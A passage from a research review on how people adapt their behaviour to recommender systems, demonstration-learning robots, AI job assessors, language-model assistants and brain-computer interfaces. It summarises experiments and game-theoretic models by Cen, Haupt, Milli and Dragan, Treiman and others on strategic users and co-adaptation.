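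Data from real platforms could settle this question, but ordinary activity logs don't record why someone clicked. The closest evidence comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a large randomised experiment on a working platform. The platform ran a temporary campaign meant to promote social good, and its recommender system learned from how people behaved in response. The changes in people's engagement persisted after the campaign ended. The experiment didn't test whether anyone was trying to influence their feed, but it shows that a temporary change in behaviour can have lasting effects on a real system, which strategic users depend on. It also shows that a system may treat behaviour as a sign of taste when something else prompted it.

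Simulated users are not a good substitute for data from real people. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* compared participants' answers with those of language models imitating each of them, and the simulated "twins" greatly overstated how strategic people are. On Netflix, 99.5% of the twins reported using thumbs-up or thumbs-down to steer recommendations, versus 54% of the people they were imitating.

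People also adapt their behaviour for reasons other than shaping their own feeds. In the survey by Fedorova and colleagues, 32 of the 100 participants had tried to influence what other people see. One liked, shared and saved a stranger's fundraising video to help it spread. Another didn't react to a sensational news story, to avoid spreading misinformation. In the larger survey, 11% of TikTok users and 7% of Netflix users said they watch or like things they don't particularly enjoy, out of politeness or to support whoever made them. A system that treats these actions as evidence of taste will infer the wrong preferences.

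### Telling the system directly

Many platforms have controls that let people state their preferences directly instead of showing them through their behaviour. A person can mark a post as "Not interested", block an account, choose topics or turn personalisation off. Li and colleagues found that 21 of their 34 participants used "Not interested", far more than used any other control. Four followed hashtags, three chose topics, three reported something and three turned personalisation off.

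Some users complained that "Not interested" worked slowly or only partly. One said she stopped seeing posts closely related to the one she had marked but kept seeing somewhat related ones, so she used the button less. Two had to press it several times before they noticed much difference. Such complaints don't prove that the button is ineffective, since a user can't see what her feed would have looked like if she hadn't pressed it. To find out, researchers would have to compare her feed with those of similar people who saw the same posts and didn't press the button.

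One problem is that "Not interested" can mean many things. Interviewees pressed it because a subject bored them, because a post was an advertisement, or because it was badly made. One participant liked fashion but not every style of it, so a mark against one outfit shouldn't have counted against fashion in general. This is another case of underdetermination, since pressing the button indicates that something about the post was wrong, but the system has to infer what.

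People also use these controls strategically. One participant recommended marking many similar posts as "Not interested" to make room for more unusual ones, which people could do even if they didn't find the similar posts dull. The listener who gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated did much the same thing. When people know that their feedback will affect what they see next, they may use it to request content rather than to give their opinion.

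Choosing topics avoids some of this ambiguity because it lets people name what they want. But participants who had chosen topics rarely updated their choices. Some hadn't noticed that they could, and others saw no need. Three participants turned personalisation off because they worried about privacy or addiction, but all three turned it back on when their feeds became less relevant and engaging.

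People may want to manage their recommendations only up to a point. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, people who were offered a list of possible controls over recommendations chose about two on average for each platform, while their simulated twins chose nearly five. Swiping past a video takes less effort than explaining what was wrong with it, and one interview participant called swiping the quickest way to deal with unwanted videos.

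## What does a recommender system learn from people who adapt to it?

When someone swipes past a video she would have enjoyed, the recommender system can't detect her reason. It can only compare the swipe with its user model's prediction. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) model this exchange as a repeated game between one user and one platform, and work out what the platform ends up learning.

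The platform first commits to an algorithm. In each round it recommends an item, the user responds (such as by clicking or skipping), and both receive a payoff. The platform has a set of candidate user models, each assigning a probability to every possible response. After each response, the platform reweights the candidates by Bayes' rule, much as an observer does with a robot's possible goals.

In this model, the naive user maximises her immediate payoff, U(item, response), while the strategic user picks the policy that maximises the expected value of

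U(item 1, response 1) + … + U(item T, response T)

where the later items depend on her earlier responses. In the 2023 paper, she knows exactly how the algorithm works and cares only about her payoff once the user model has settled. The version behind the music-player experiment is more realistic, since Cen and colleagues let the user act on her own belief about the algorithm, which may be wrong.

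### A skipped cat video

Suppose a user would enjoy a cat video but expects that watching it will fill her feed with cats. The table gives invented values for the video and the five items that follow it.

| | Value now | Value of the next five items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She watches, and the next five are all cats | 1 | 5 × 0.3 | 2.5 |
| She skips, and the next five are mixed | 0 | 5 × 0.6 | 3.0 |
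| The platform knows her tastes | 1 | 5 × 0.7 | 4.5 |

A naive user watches the video and ends up with a payoff of 2.5. A strategic user skips it and gets 3.0, but the platform records a dislike she doesn't have. Her payoff is still 1.5 less than it would be if the platform had correctly recorded that she wanted one cat video and then something else.

Whether skipping benefits her also depends on how long she plans to stay. Each later item is worth 0.3 more after a skip, so it takes at least four of them to make up for the video she skipped. Someone with the same tastes who has time for only three more items is better off watching it. If the platform treats both responses as direct evidence of taste, it will infer that the two people have different tastes.

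The platform wrongly assumes that a user who watches one cat video wants five more, because none of its user models describes a person who likes only an occasional one. Cen and colleagues call a platform misspecified when none of its models matches how the user would behave if she were naive.

### When a false user model helps both sides

A strategic user can partly make up for a platform's misspecified model of its users. In a simplified example from Cen and colleagues, a platform divides films into horror and comedy and models each user as someone who clicks only on horror, only on comedy, or on anything. The platform earns 1 from every click. The user gains 1 by clicking on a film she likes and loses 1 by clicking on one she doesn't.

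In an invented example, a platform has ten horror films and ten comedies, and a user likes eight of the horror films and four of the comedies. The platform considers three models of her, in which she clicks only on horror films, only on comedies, or on anything. If she is naive, she clicks on all twelve films she likes. A single click on a comedy rules out the horror-only model, which gives that click a probability of zero, and a click on a horror film likewise rules out the comedy-only model. The platform is left with the third model, so it shows her all twenty films equally often, and she clicks on 60% of what she sees.

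A strategic user never clicks on a comedy, so the platform settles on the horror-only model. It shows her almost only horror, and she clicks on 80% of it. Both she and the platform do better, even though the model is wrong about her and she misses four comedies she would have liked.

Cen and colleagues prove that in this setting, as long as the algorithm stays the same, the platform never earns less from a strategic user than from a naive one. The result extends to other settings if the user's interests are close enough to the platform's. They describe the user's behaviour as a form of coordination. It resembles a convention because "horror only" describes her taste poorly but is a useful signal between her and the platform.

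### When the algorithm changes

Suppose the platform considers adding a filter for toxic films. The filter would remove seven of the horror films she likes and the six comedies she dislikes. The table shows the share of her recommendations she would click on, depending on which films she responds to. It excludes the few recommendations that the algorithm makes at random.

| | Clicks only on horror | Clicks only on comedy | Clicks on everything she likes |
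|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| With the filter | 33% | 100% | 71% |

With the filter, a strategic user would do best to click only on comedies, and the platform would get a click from every film it showed her. But the platform only has data from when she avoided comedies, so its user model predicts that she will never click on one. Because the filter removes more horror than comedy, comedies would make up slightly more of the random recommendations. The platform would therefore expect to lose a few clicks and might reject a filter that would have benefited both sides. If she had been naive, her clicks would have shown that she liked four of the comedies.

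A stronger, general theorem shows that the platform's forecast can be almost as wrong as possible, even if its user models can describe almost any behaviour and the new algorithm differs only slightly from the old one. If users are naive, sufficiently detailed user models make the forecast as accurate as the platform likes. However, the theorem shows only that some combination of tastes and algorithms produces the large error, not how often such combinations occur on real platforms.

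Cen and colleagues cite reports that Uber drivers changed which rides they accepted and cancelled after Uber changed its system. This is some evidence from outside the model that behaviour depends on the algorithm, as the theorem assumes, but it doesn't show that Uber's forecasts were wrong. A platform can try a new algorithm on a small group instead of forecasting from old data. But if users need weeks to notice a change and adapt, a short trial will mostly measure how their old habits work under the new algorithm.

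The model also treats the user's tastes as fixed, but *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that recommendations can change them.

### Why better user models may not help

Cen and colleagues prove that an obvious remedy, giving the platform a richer set of user models, can backfire, because a strategic user may depend on the platform misreading her in a particular way. Suppose the platform with the cat videos adds a model of people who skip cat videos they secretly like, and starts showing them more. Skipping no longer works, so the user has to do something further from her real tastes, such as marking every cat video "Not interested". The platform then gets fewer clicks and worse data than before.

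Switching from likes to a less deliberate signal, such as how long people pause on each post, may not help for long, since people can start to control their pauses once they find out that pauses are being measured.

Cen and colleagues recommend giving people less reason to adapt. They call a platform trustworthy if a user gains nothing by being strategic and a naive user's long-run payoff is above some minimum. The minimum matters because a platform that recommended only videos everyone hates would also give users no reason to be strategic.

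They propose two ways to achieve this. One is to offer several algorithms, as Twitter did with its personalised, chronological and trending feeds. Someone who shops for everyday clothes one week and a wedding outfit the next could then choose a suitable algorithm for each, and the platform wouldn't have to guess which she was doing. The other is to give people easy ways to report that recommendations don't suit them, which would also show the platform where its user models fail.

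The paper doesn't test these suggestions. The interviews with Chinese users give some reason to doubt them, since people who could choose topics rarely updated their choices, and some used "Not interested" strategically.

### Exaggerating what sets you apart

So far the platform has dealt with one person at a time, but real systems also compare each person with others, which makes unusual tastes especially informative. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, argue that this comparison leads people to exaggerate what sets them apart, even if the platform wants exactly what its users want.

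Haupt and colleagues' model has two stages. During a "cold start", the platform shows a new user a random mix of videos and counts how many of each kind she watches. It uses the counts to choose one kind to recommend from then on. Haupt and colleagues prove that if people care enough about the later recommendations, honest viewing is not an equilibrium, which means at least some people would gain by changing what they watch. The proof assumes that the platform takes the counts at face value and recommends at least two kinds of video across its users, and that everyone likes some but not all videos of each kind.

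Their main example has a majority and a minority. Each group has its own favourite kind of video, and both like mainstream videos. The platform recommends the minority's favourites to anyone who has watched at least one of them, and also to anyone who has watched nothing at all. Everyone else gets the majority's favourites. Suppose a minority user likes 90% of the mainstream videos, 90% of her own group's favourites and none of the majority's. Later recommendations count twice as much as the cold start. The model's formulas then give these averages:

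| | Enjoyment in the cold start | Chance of the right recommendations | Later enjoyment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches everything she likes | 0.60 | 81% | 1.45 | 2.05 |
| Skips mainstream videos | 0.30 | 100% | 1.80 | 2.10 |

A minority user who skips mainstream videos halves her enjoyment at the start, but she removes the risk that the platform will mistake her for a majority user. Majority users have almost nothing to gain by misrepresenting their tastes, because watching mainstream videos is already evidence that they belong to the majority. It is therefore mainly minority users who have to give up enjoyment to be understood.

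The arrangement is partly self-fulfilling. The platform treats watching a mainstream video as evidence that someone belongs to the majority, so minority users avoid such videos, which strengthens the evidence. Haupt and colleagues prove that when there are two types of user and one distorts its viewing, each member of that group would do at least as well if the other members were honest. The others' exaggeration leads the platform to predict more extreme behaviour from the whole group.

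If the platform instead treats an empty history as a sign of the majority, skipping mainstream videos doesn't help her. She then benefits from watching even minority videos she dislikes, to make sure that at least one is on record. In the published example, minority users both skip mainstream videos and watch minority videos they dislike, but this doesn't follow from the platform's rule, because someone who has watched nothing from the other two categories is certain to get the minority's favourites anyway. The printed formula for the minority's size also makes it more than half the population. This looks like a sign error, and correcting it gives between 42% and 44%.

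The example is also less clear about who is worse off overall. People watch fewer than one video on average before the platform decides, and more than half of the majority watch none, so they get the minority's favourites, which they don't like. The theorem shows only that somebody will distort their viewing, so the unequal burden is a feature of one example. Milli, Dragan and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, prove a firmer result about a related problem, in which people adapt to get a favourable decision from an institution. When the institution makes its decision rule more resistant to such behaviour, it gains at the expense of the people it judges, and disadvantaged groups can bear more of the harm.

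Haupt and colleagues suggest several changes to the platform. It could ignore mainstream videos when choosing recommendations, and tell users so, which would let the minority watch them freely. But the platform would then have less evidence and might recommend the wrong things more often. It could also assume that the minority is larger than the data suggest, at the risk of misjudging more people in the majority. Or it could choose better videos for the cold start, though videos that everyone likes reveal little about how people differ.

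They also surveyed 100 TikTok users in the United States, and about 60% said they do something to influence their feed. One reported engaging with videos of the right type "even if I don't really love the content of that specific video". When asked what they would watch to see more sport, most respondents chose videos about beard-cutting or weight loss. More than half explained their choices by saying which topics are traditionally for men or for women. People seem to use stereotypes when they decide how to signal a taste, at least in hypothetical cases. But the survey didn't compare people with common and uncommon tastes, so it can't show whether minorities give up more.

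### Acting together

People who already get good recommendations sometimes change their behaviour to help others. On TikTok, some readers believed the algorithm was suppressing marginalised authors, so they organised to interact more with those authors' content. Fedorova and colleagues ask when such a campaign could work.

The platform keeps ratings in a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each item. It can't learn everything, so it keeps only the strongest patterns in the grid. A pattern's strength is its singular value. In the simplest case, where a group likes one item and nobody else does, this is the square root of the sum of the squared ratings for that item.

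For example, suppose 100 readers rate a popular novel 1, and 16 others rate a niche novel 1 and like nothing else. These two patterns have strengths of 10 and 4. If the platform discards patterns weaker than 5, it loses all record of the niche readers' taste and recommends the popular novel to everyone. Now suppose 20 fans of the popular novel volunteer to rate the niche novel 0.9 as well. The weaker pattern's strength rises to about 5.3, so the platform keeps it. The platform then recommends the niche novel to the 16 niche readers and still recommends the popular one to the 20 fans, because they rated it higher.

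Fedorova and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a campaign like this improves recommendations for some of the minority without making them worse for anyone. The volunteers have to raise their ratings enough for the platform to detect, but not so much that it wrongly infers the niche novel is their own favourite. A bigger campaign isn't always better. In the example, if all 100 fans joined, the strength of the second pattern would fall to about 2.9, because liking the two novels would look like a single shared taste. The platform would discard the difference, and the niche readers would get the popular novel again.

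The main theorem assumes that the majority and minority have no favourites in common, that the people being helped like only one item, and that all volunteers raise their ratings by the same amount. An appendix relaxes some of these assumptions. The volunteers also need to know a good deal about other people's ratings and what the platform discards, although the method for choosing how much to raise ratings tolerates some error. They gain nothing themselves, so they have to care about the people they are helping.

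The platform gains too, even though many campaigners see themselves as protesting against it. If its goal is accurate recommendations, it benefits because more people get what they like. It also benefits, almost by definition, if its goal is engagement, because engagement in the model is the sum of the ratings that the campaign has raised.

To test the idea with looser assumptions, Fedorova and colleagues trained a language model on data from 85,238 Goodreads users to recommend young-adult books. They then altered the data to simulate 80% of the readers of the most popular books each adding one of ten neglected books to their shelves and interacting with an earlier book by one of the same authors. The model had to pick two books out of four for each test user. Before the change, it picked the neglected books for 7% to 58% of the readers who wanted them, depending on the author. After the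 change, it picked them for 90% to 100%, and its overall accuracy barely fell.

Each of those percentages comes from only 10 to 26 readers, and no real campaign is likely to recruit 80% of a site's mainstream users. The researchers expect smaller campaigns to work too, but they didn't test any. They also didn't measure whether the TikTok campaigns changed what other people saw.

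## How do people adapt to assistants and robots that learn from them?

Someone who swipes past a video to improve her feed can only hope that the app interprets the swipe as she intends, whereas a person demonstrating a task to a robot usually knows that it is supposed to learn from her, so she can teach it openly. This should make her goal easier to infer, but how much easier depends on whether the robot's software takes into account that she is teaching.

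### Doing a task and showing it

A cook alone in her kitchen simply washes her hands after handling raw chicken. If she is teaching a beginner, she may wash them slowly where he can see, so that he learns to keep raw chicken away from other food. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar example to introduce a model of how teachers choose their actions.

The model starts with an observer who assumes that a person is only doing the task and uses inverse planning to calculate P(R | path), the probability that she has the reward function R. A teacher anticipates the observer's calculation and picks her path accordingly:

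P(path | R, showing) ∝ P(R | path)^α

When α is 0, she picks at random. As α rises, she becomes more likely to pick the path that makes the observer most confident of R. A good demonstration therefore has to fit the right answer and rule out the wrong ones. For example, the numbers 2, 18 and 202 are better for teaching someone what even numbers are than 2, 2 and 2.

Ho and colleagues tested the model on 59 people, who moved around a small grid with three possible goals. Some participants earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal. The others had to show a partner which goal was correct, and their bonus depended on how well the partner then did. When the correct goal was in the upper right and another was in the lower right, people could go right first or up first. Going up first is more informative because it is evidence against the lower goal. On the trials where the model predicted a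 difference between the groups, people who were showing a partner took the more informative path 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 times for people who were only doing the task. The people who were showing did this even though the end of either path would have revealed the goal.

In a second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. They knew which colours were safe and which would lose them two points. Participants who were just doing the task took efficient routes, while those who were demonstrating it wandered over several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. On average, the demonstrators returned to a square they had already visited 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the other group.

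Both groups earned about the same number of points (p = 0.80). Extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would give up to teach. The detours did help a standard learning algorithm. Ho and colleagues found that it estimated the rewards more accurately from the showing paths than from the doing paths, even though it assumed that everyone was just doing the task.

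A learner who knows he is watching a demonstration could learn more from it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that pauses, repetitions and exaggerations carry special meaning only when both people understand that the demonstrator is trying to convey something. A robot's software may misjudge whether a person is trying to communicate.

### Mistaking one for the other

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person literal if she simply does the task, and pedagogic if she chooses her actions to teach the robot. They also call a robot literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of person it assumes she is.

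In their example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and has to infer whether walking on the grass is too by watching a person take a walk. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that she can. Suppose the robot starts out thinking that the grass is as likely to be allowed as not. If the person walks on the grass, the robot concludes that it is allowed, whichever kind of person it assumes she is. If she takes the pavement, a robot that assumes she is literal lowers its probability that the grass is allowed to one third, because she might have taken the pavement anyway. A robot that assumes she is pedagogic lowers it to zero, because she would have walked on the grass if it were allowed.

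Some invented numbers show the harm a wrong assumption can do. Suppose crossing permitted grass saves the robot two minutes, asking the person first takes half a minute, and crossing forbidden grass does damage equivalent to four lost minutes. After seeing the person take the pavement, the literal robot should ask, given what it believes, while the pedagogic robot should go round.

| Person | Robot | What happens | Average minutes saved |
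|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | The robot always makes the right choice | 1.00 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | The robot asks a question that her walk has already answered | 0.75 |
| Literal | Literal | The robot asks more often, because her walk reveals less | 0.625 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | The robot sometimes avoids grass it could have crossed | 0.50 |

Milli and Dragan prove that, apart from possible ties, the four pairs come in this order in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff. The proof compares each row with the next. With a pedagogic person, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal one because its assumption is correct. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one because she chooses her actions to help that robot. With a literal person, the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic one because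 its assumption is the correct one. So it is worse to interpret a literal person pedagogically than a pedagogic person literally. The literal robot misses some of what a pedagogic person conveys, but the pedagogic robot finds a message in something a literal person did for no particular reason.

Milli and Dragan conclude that it may be safer to build a literal robot. The literal robot does have the better worst case, but the two mismatched pairs differ in the person as well as the robot, and a designer can usually choose only the robot. In the grass example, the literal robot saves between 0.625 and 0.75 minutes, and the pedagogic robot saves between 0.5 and 1. If more than a third of people teach, the pedagogic robot saves more time on average.

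The better argument for literal robots comes from real demonstrations. Milli and Dragan gave each robot the paths that people had taken across the coloured tiles and had it guess which of the eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours was correct. The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching, as the theorem predicts. But with people who were teaching, the pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one. That difference wasn't significant, but the pedagogic robot should have had an advantage, especially since its model of teachers had been tuned to match these demonstrations.

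Part of the explanation is that people vary. The literal model fit better for 89.7% of the people doing the task, but the pedagogic model fit better for only 70% of the people who were supposed to be teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal one in this simulation, so real teachers must also differ from the model in ways the researchers haven't identified.

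Milli and Dragan gave the robot a model of people that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour. It predicted people's actions much better but didn't improve the robot's guesses about their goals. They show that a model can even be better at predicting behaviour and worse for inferring goals. Suppose only people who want tea point at the kettle. A model that greatly underestimates how often they do so will predict their behaviour badly, but a robot using it will still correctly infer that anyone who points at the kettle wants tea.

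### Training a machine to be fair

In these demonstrations, the person and the learner benefit from the same result. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) studied people whose interests could conflict with the machine's. It used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

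Each participant responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6, half from an AI and half from other people. Some participants learned that their responses would train an AI that they would face in a later session. In the first experiment, with 213 people, this group rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than a control group that wasn't training an AI (p = 0.01).

These participants may have rejected more unfair offers to get better offers for themselves later. To test this, the second experiment, with about 335 people, added a group who knew that only other participants would face the AI. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and about as many as people who were training an AI for themselves.

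Researchers often express the size of such effects as a standardised difference, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Treiman and colleagues' test statistics correspond to a difference of about 0.36 in the first experiment. In the second, the difference was about 0.62 for people training an AI for themselves and about 0.69 for people training one for others.

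Rejecting $3 cost a person at most 15 cents, because the bonus was 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round. People in the training groups saw a picture of a webcam in every round to remind them that an AI was learning from them. Some may have been stricter because they felt watched.

The researchers didn't tell participants how the AI would learn, so participants had to guess. Rejecting a low offer makes sense whether they expected the AI to copy their idea of fairness or to look for offers that people would accept, so the experiment can't distinguish these beliefs. Treiman and colleagues expect that people would behave differently if they knew what the AI was trying to achieve.

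Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report the same kind of change across five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to the WashU news release *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants could later play again, knowing that their responses would not train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept up their changed behaviour. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as habit, though people may also have wanted to be consistent. Either way, developers can't necessarily find out how people normally behave by telling them that the training is over.

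In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI to respond to proposals instead of making them. They were told that they or other participants would later make proposals to this AI. To earn the most money, those who expected to make the proposals themselves should have accepted low offers during training, so that the AI would learn to accept their own low offers later. But participants rejected unfair offers. The researchers take this as a sign that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on calculation. However, someone who had thought carefully and decided that an AI should accept only fair offers would also have rejected the unfair ones.

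A system trained on these responses would overestimate how strongly people insist on fair splits when no machine is learning from them. This is a mistake if the system is meant to predict ordinary bargaining. But if participants were trying to show how an AI should behave, their changed responses are better evidence of that than their usual ones would be.

### Describing oneself to an AI assessor

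Job applicants assessed by AI also have to guess its criteria. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants and finds that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they think an AI will assess them. The table shows results from four studies. The last row gives the effect as a correlation, r, because that study used ranks.

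| Study | People | Measure | Human assessor | AI assessor | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers applying for a job | 278 | From 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical) | 4.02 | 4.41 | 0.25 |
| Imagined college application | 513 | Analytical approach, 1 to 7 | 5.59 | 6.00 | 0.44 |
| Imagined college application | 513 | Intuitive approach, 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 4.20 | −0.43 |
| Two-session study, first session | 1,138 | Analytical approach, 1 to 7 | 5.60 | 5.85 | 0.26 |
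| Application to join a research pool | 1,789 | Total rank of four analytical traits (lower is more analytical) | 18 | 16 | r = 0.11 |

The freelancers were answering a real advertisement, but the researchers could not guarantee random assignment to the two versions. The research pool was also real, and its members were randomly assigned. Participants ranked four analytical and four intuitive traits by how well each described them. The ranks of the analytical traits could add up to between 10 and 26, and 18 meant no overall preference. The typical participant favoured neither type of trait for a human assessor and slightly favoured the analytical traits for an AI.

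People expected the AI to value analytical traits. In the college study, participants rated their assessor's emphasis on these traits at 5.79 out of 7 if the assessor was an AI and 4.19 if it was a human, a standardised difference of 1.23. To test whether this belief changed how people presented themselves, Goergen and colleagues asked some participants to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. They then ranked their traits much as people with a human assessor did. In another study, participants wrote down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition, and they presented themselves as slightly more intuitive than people with a human assessor. Some of them may simply have been following a strong hint, but the two studies together are good evidence that the belief affects how people present themselves.

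The belief may be wrong, and Goergen and colleagues point out that AI systems are getting better at detecting and interpreting emotion. A wrong belief can lead people to present themselves less accurately, as a folk theory about how a feed works can.

In the two-session study, a third group was asked how they approach tasks, with no mention of assessment. They averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for people with a human assessor and 5.85 for people with an AI. If 5.42 is close to the truth, people exaggerate how analytical they are to both assessors, but more to the AI. Goergen and colleagues calculate that if an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would get the job with an AI assessor but not with a human one. That percentage overstates the AI's effect if it includes people whose answers would have varied between sessions anyway.

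Outside the experiments, the evidence is weaker. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 people who had taken a game-based hiring test. Those who suspected an algorithm was more involved reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12, and people who adjust their behaviour may be more inclined to suspect an algorithm. Many employers use AI for the early stages of hiring and leave the final decision to a person. When an experiment tested that arrangement, people's self-descriptions fell between those for an AI alone and those for a human alone.

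The theorem about literal and pedagogic robots doesn't apply here, because an applicant wants the job whether or not she is the best candidate. But a similar mismatch could occur if an employer's software marked all applicants down to correct for exaggeration, because those who had described themselves plainly would lose out.

### Sharing control of a robot

Aronson and Short (2024) studied how people change their control inputs in shared control, where software adds movements to those a person makes with a joystick or similar device. Suppose a woman wants the left of two cups, but the software pulls the robot arm towards the right one. If she pushes the joystick further left than she would need to without help, she gives the software clearer evidence of her goal, just as the robot's wide swing makes its goal clearer to a person.

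Her adaptation makes the software harder to train. Recordings of people steering an arm without help contain only ordinary movements, so software trained on them will treat her exaggerated push as an ordinary one. That usually does little harm, since the push still points the right way. Software trained on experienced users might learn to expect a large push from anyone who wants the left cup. It could then infer that a newcomer who pushes gently to the left wants the right one. A change in someone's inputs also doesn't prove that she is signalling to the software, since she may just be resisting a movement she doesn't want. To tell the difference, researchers would have to test whether she also exaggerates when the arm is already going the right way.

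People can also become easier to read without changing how they act. Tung and colleagues (2023) propose arranging the workspace so that a robot can predict human movement more easily. Suppose a person, instead of the robot, reaches for one of the two cups in the earlier example. Placing the cups twice as far apart raises the probability assigned to the true goal, a quarter of the way through a straight reach, from 0.69 to 0.94. This is slightly better than the result with the bent path, and the person can reach naturally. However, the reach is about 8% longer and the table has to be larger.

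Rearranging the table also avoids the question of whether she is literal or pedagogic, because both kinds of people would now take much the same path. But it works only if the designer knows the possible goals in advance and can move them. The calculation also depends on people reaching fairly directly for what they want, so a person who reaches around a hot pan or changes her mind halfway can still mislead the robot.

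### Rewording requests and editing memories

People who type requests to a language-model assistant are already trying to be understood, and they can adapt by rephrasing a question it misread, saying who the answer is for, or giving an example of what they want. Some assistants also keep notes about their users that users can read and delete. If a man asks for vegan recipes for a friend who is coming to dinner, and the assistant stores a note that he is vegan, he can delete the note. This is far easier than correcting a recommender system through weeks of clicks.

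He can also write things that are useful but untrue. For instance, he might call himself a beginner at programming because he has noticed that this gets him shorter explanations. If the assistant stores this as a fact, it may later advise him against a project he could easily manage. The listener who skips songs she likes has the same problem.

There is much less evidence on how people adapt to these assistants than on demonstrations and assessment. Participants in the ultimatum game could only accept or reject offers, and most of those assessed by an AI rated or ranked their own traits, so neither experiment shows how often people reword a request because of what they believe about an assistant, or whether the new wording gives it a more accurate picture of them. A second request may also get a better answer because the person has worked out what she wants. To separate these explanations,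 researchers could give people different beliefs about how the same assistant interprets requests, as Cen and colleagues did with their music player, and ask them beforehand what they want from it. To study memory, they could compare people who can edit their notes with people who can't, and check whether the assistant helps the editors more on tasks they didn't have in mind when editing.

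## What happens when person and machine adapt to each other at the same time?

When a man deletes an assistant's note that he is vegan, he acts on a guess about how the assistant uses its notes. The deletion changes the assistant's next answer, which changes what he thinks it has understood and how he words his next request. This is called co-adaptation: person and machine each change their behaviour in response to the other.

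Wang and Goel (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication*, divide the loop into three stages. First, the system interprets the user from what she writes. She then infers from its reply how it has interpreted her and what it can do. When she responds, the system revises its interpretation. An error at any stage can affect the others. For example, people who think a chatbot can't follow complicated language give it simpler commands, and a chatbot that classifies a user's needs as simple gives simpler replies. These adjustments could reinforce each other until a capable chatbot and a user with complicated needs exchange only simple messages.

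### Two codes that work equally well

In *Personalizing Interfaces to Humans with User-Friendly Priors* (2024), Christie, Nemlekar and Losey describe a self-driving car with a roof light that shows the driver behind whether the car will drive aggressively or defensively. The light can be orange or off, and they point out that one driver may take orange to mean aggressive while another takes it to mean defensive.

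With two driving styles and two signals, two codes work perfectly. If the car uses orange for aggressive and the driver reads it that way, she is always right. She is also always right if both use the reverse code, so success gives neither side a reason to prefer one code. A third outcome, in which the car doesn't signal and the driver ignores the light, is useless but stable because neither gains by changing alone.

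Now suppose the car and the driver start with opposite codes. She is wrong every time, and both sides can detect the failure. After each failure, each side independently switches codes with probability p. They will agree next time only if exactly one of them switches, which has probability

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of 0.5 when p is 0.5. If both always switch, they keep swapping codes and never agree, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. If one keeps its code and the other switches, they agree at once.

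The person and the machine may have different chances of switching. If the person switches with probability p and the machine with probability q, they agree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The table also shows the average number of further attempts they need, including the successful one.

| Person switches | Machine switches | Chance of agreeing next time | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
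| 50% | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 90% | 18% | 5.6 |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 5.6 |
| 90% | 10% | 82% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 1.2 |

If a person and a machine use different codes and each switches to the other's, they still disagree, just as they would if both kept their own. The machine should therefore keep its code if the person is likely to switch, and switch if she is likely to keep hers. If she is equally likely to do either, the chance of agreement is 50% whatever the machine does.

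### Who should adapt, and how fast?

People usually can't replace one code with another in a single step, so a machine that changes quickly may undo what they have just learned. This is a problem for brain-computer interfaces, which translate brain activity into commands. The user learns to produce activity that the software, called a decoder, can recognise, while the decoder learns to recognise her activity. *Fine-Tuning Strategies for Continual Online EEG Motor Imagery Decoding* (2025) calls this a "two-learner problem" and notes that a fairly stable decoder tends to help users learn. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech interfaces, also warns that rapid updates can disrupt a skill the user has acquired. The decoder that scores best on recorded data may therefore be harder to use than a less accurate one that the user can learn.

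Changing the decoder can still help. In simulations for *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, having both the decoder and the user adapt worked better than having only the user adapt.

The speed of adaptation can also determine who benefits. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023), people moved a mouse or a finger to keep a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the person's position and on a number that the machine chose and the person couldn't see. The machine chose this number to minimise a different quantity, which partly conflicted with keeping the bar short.

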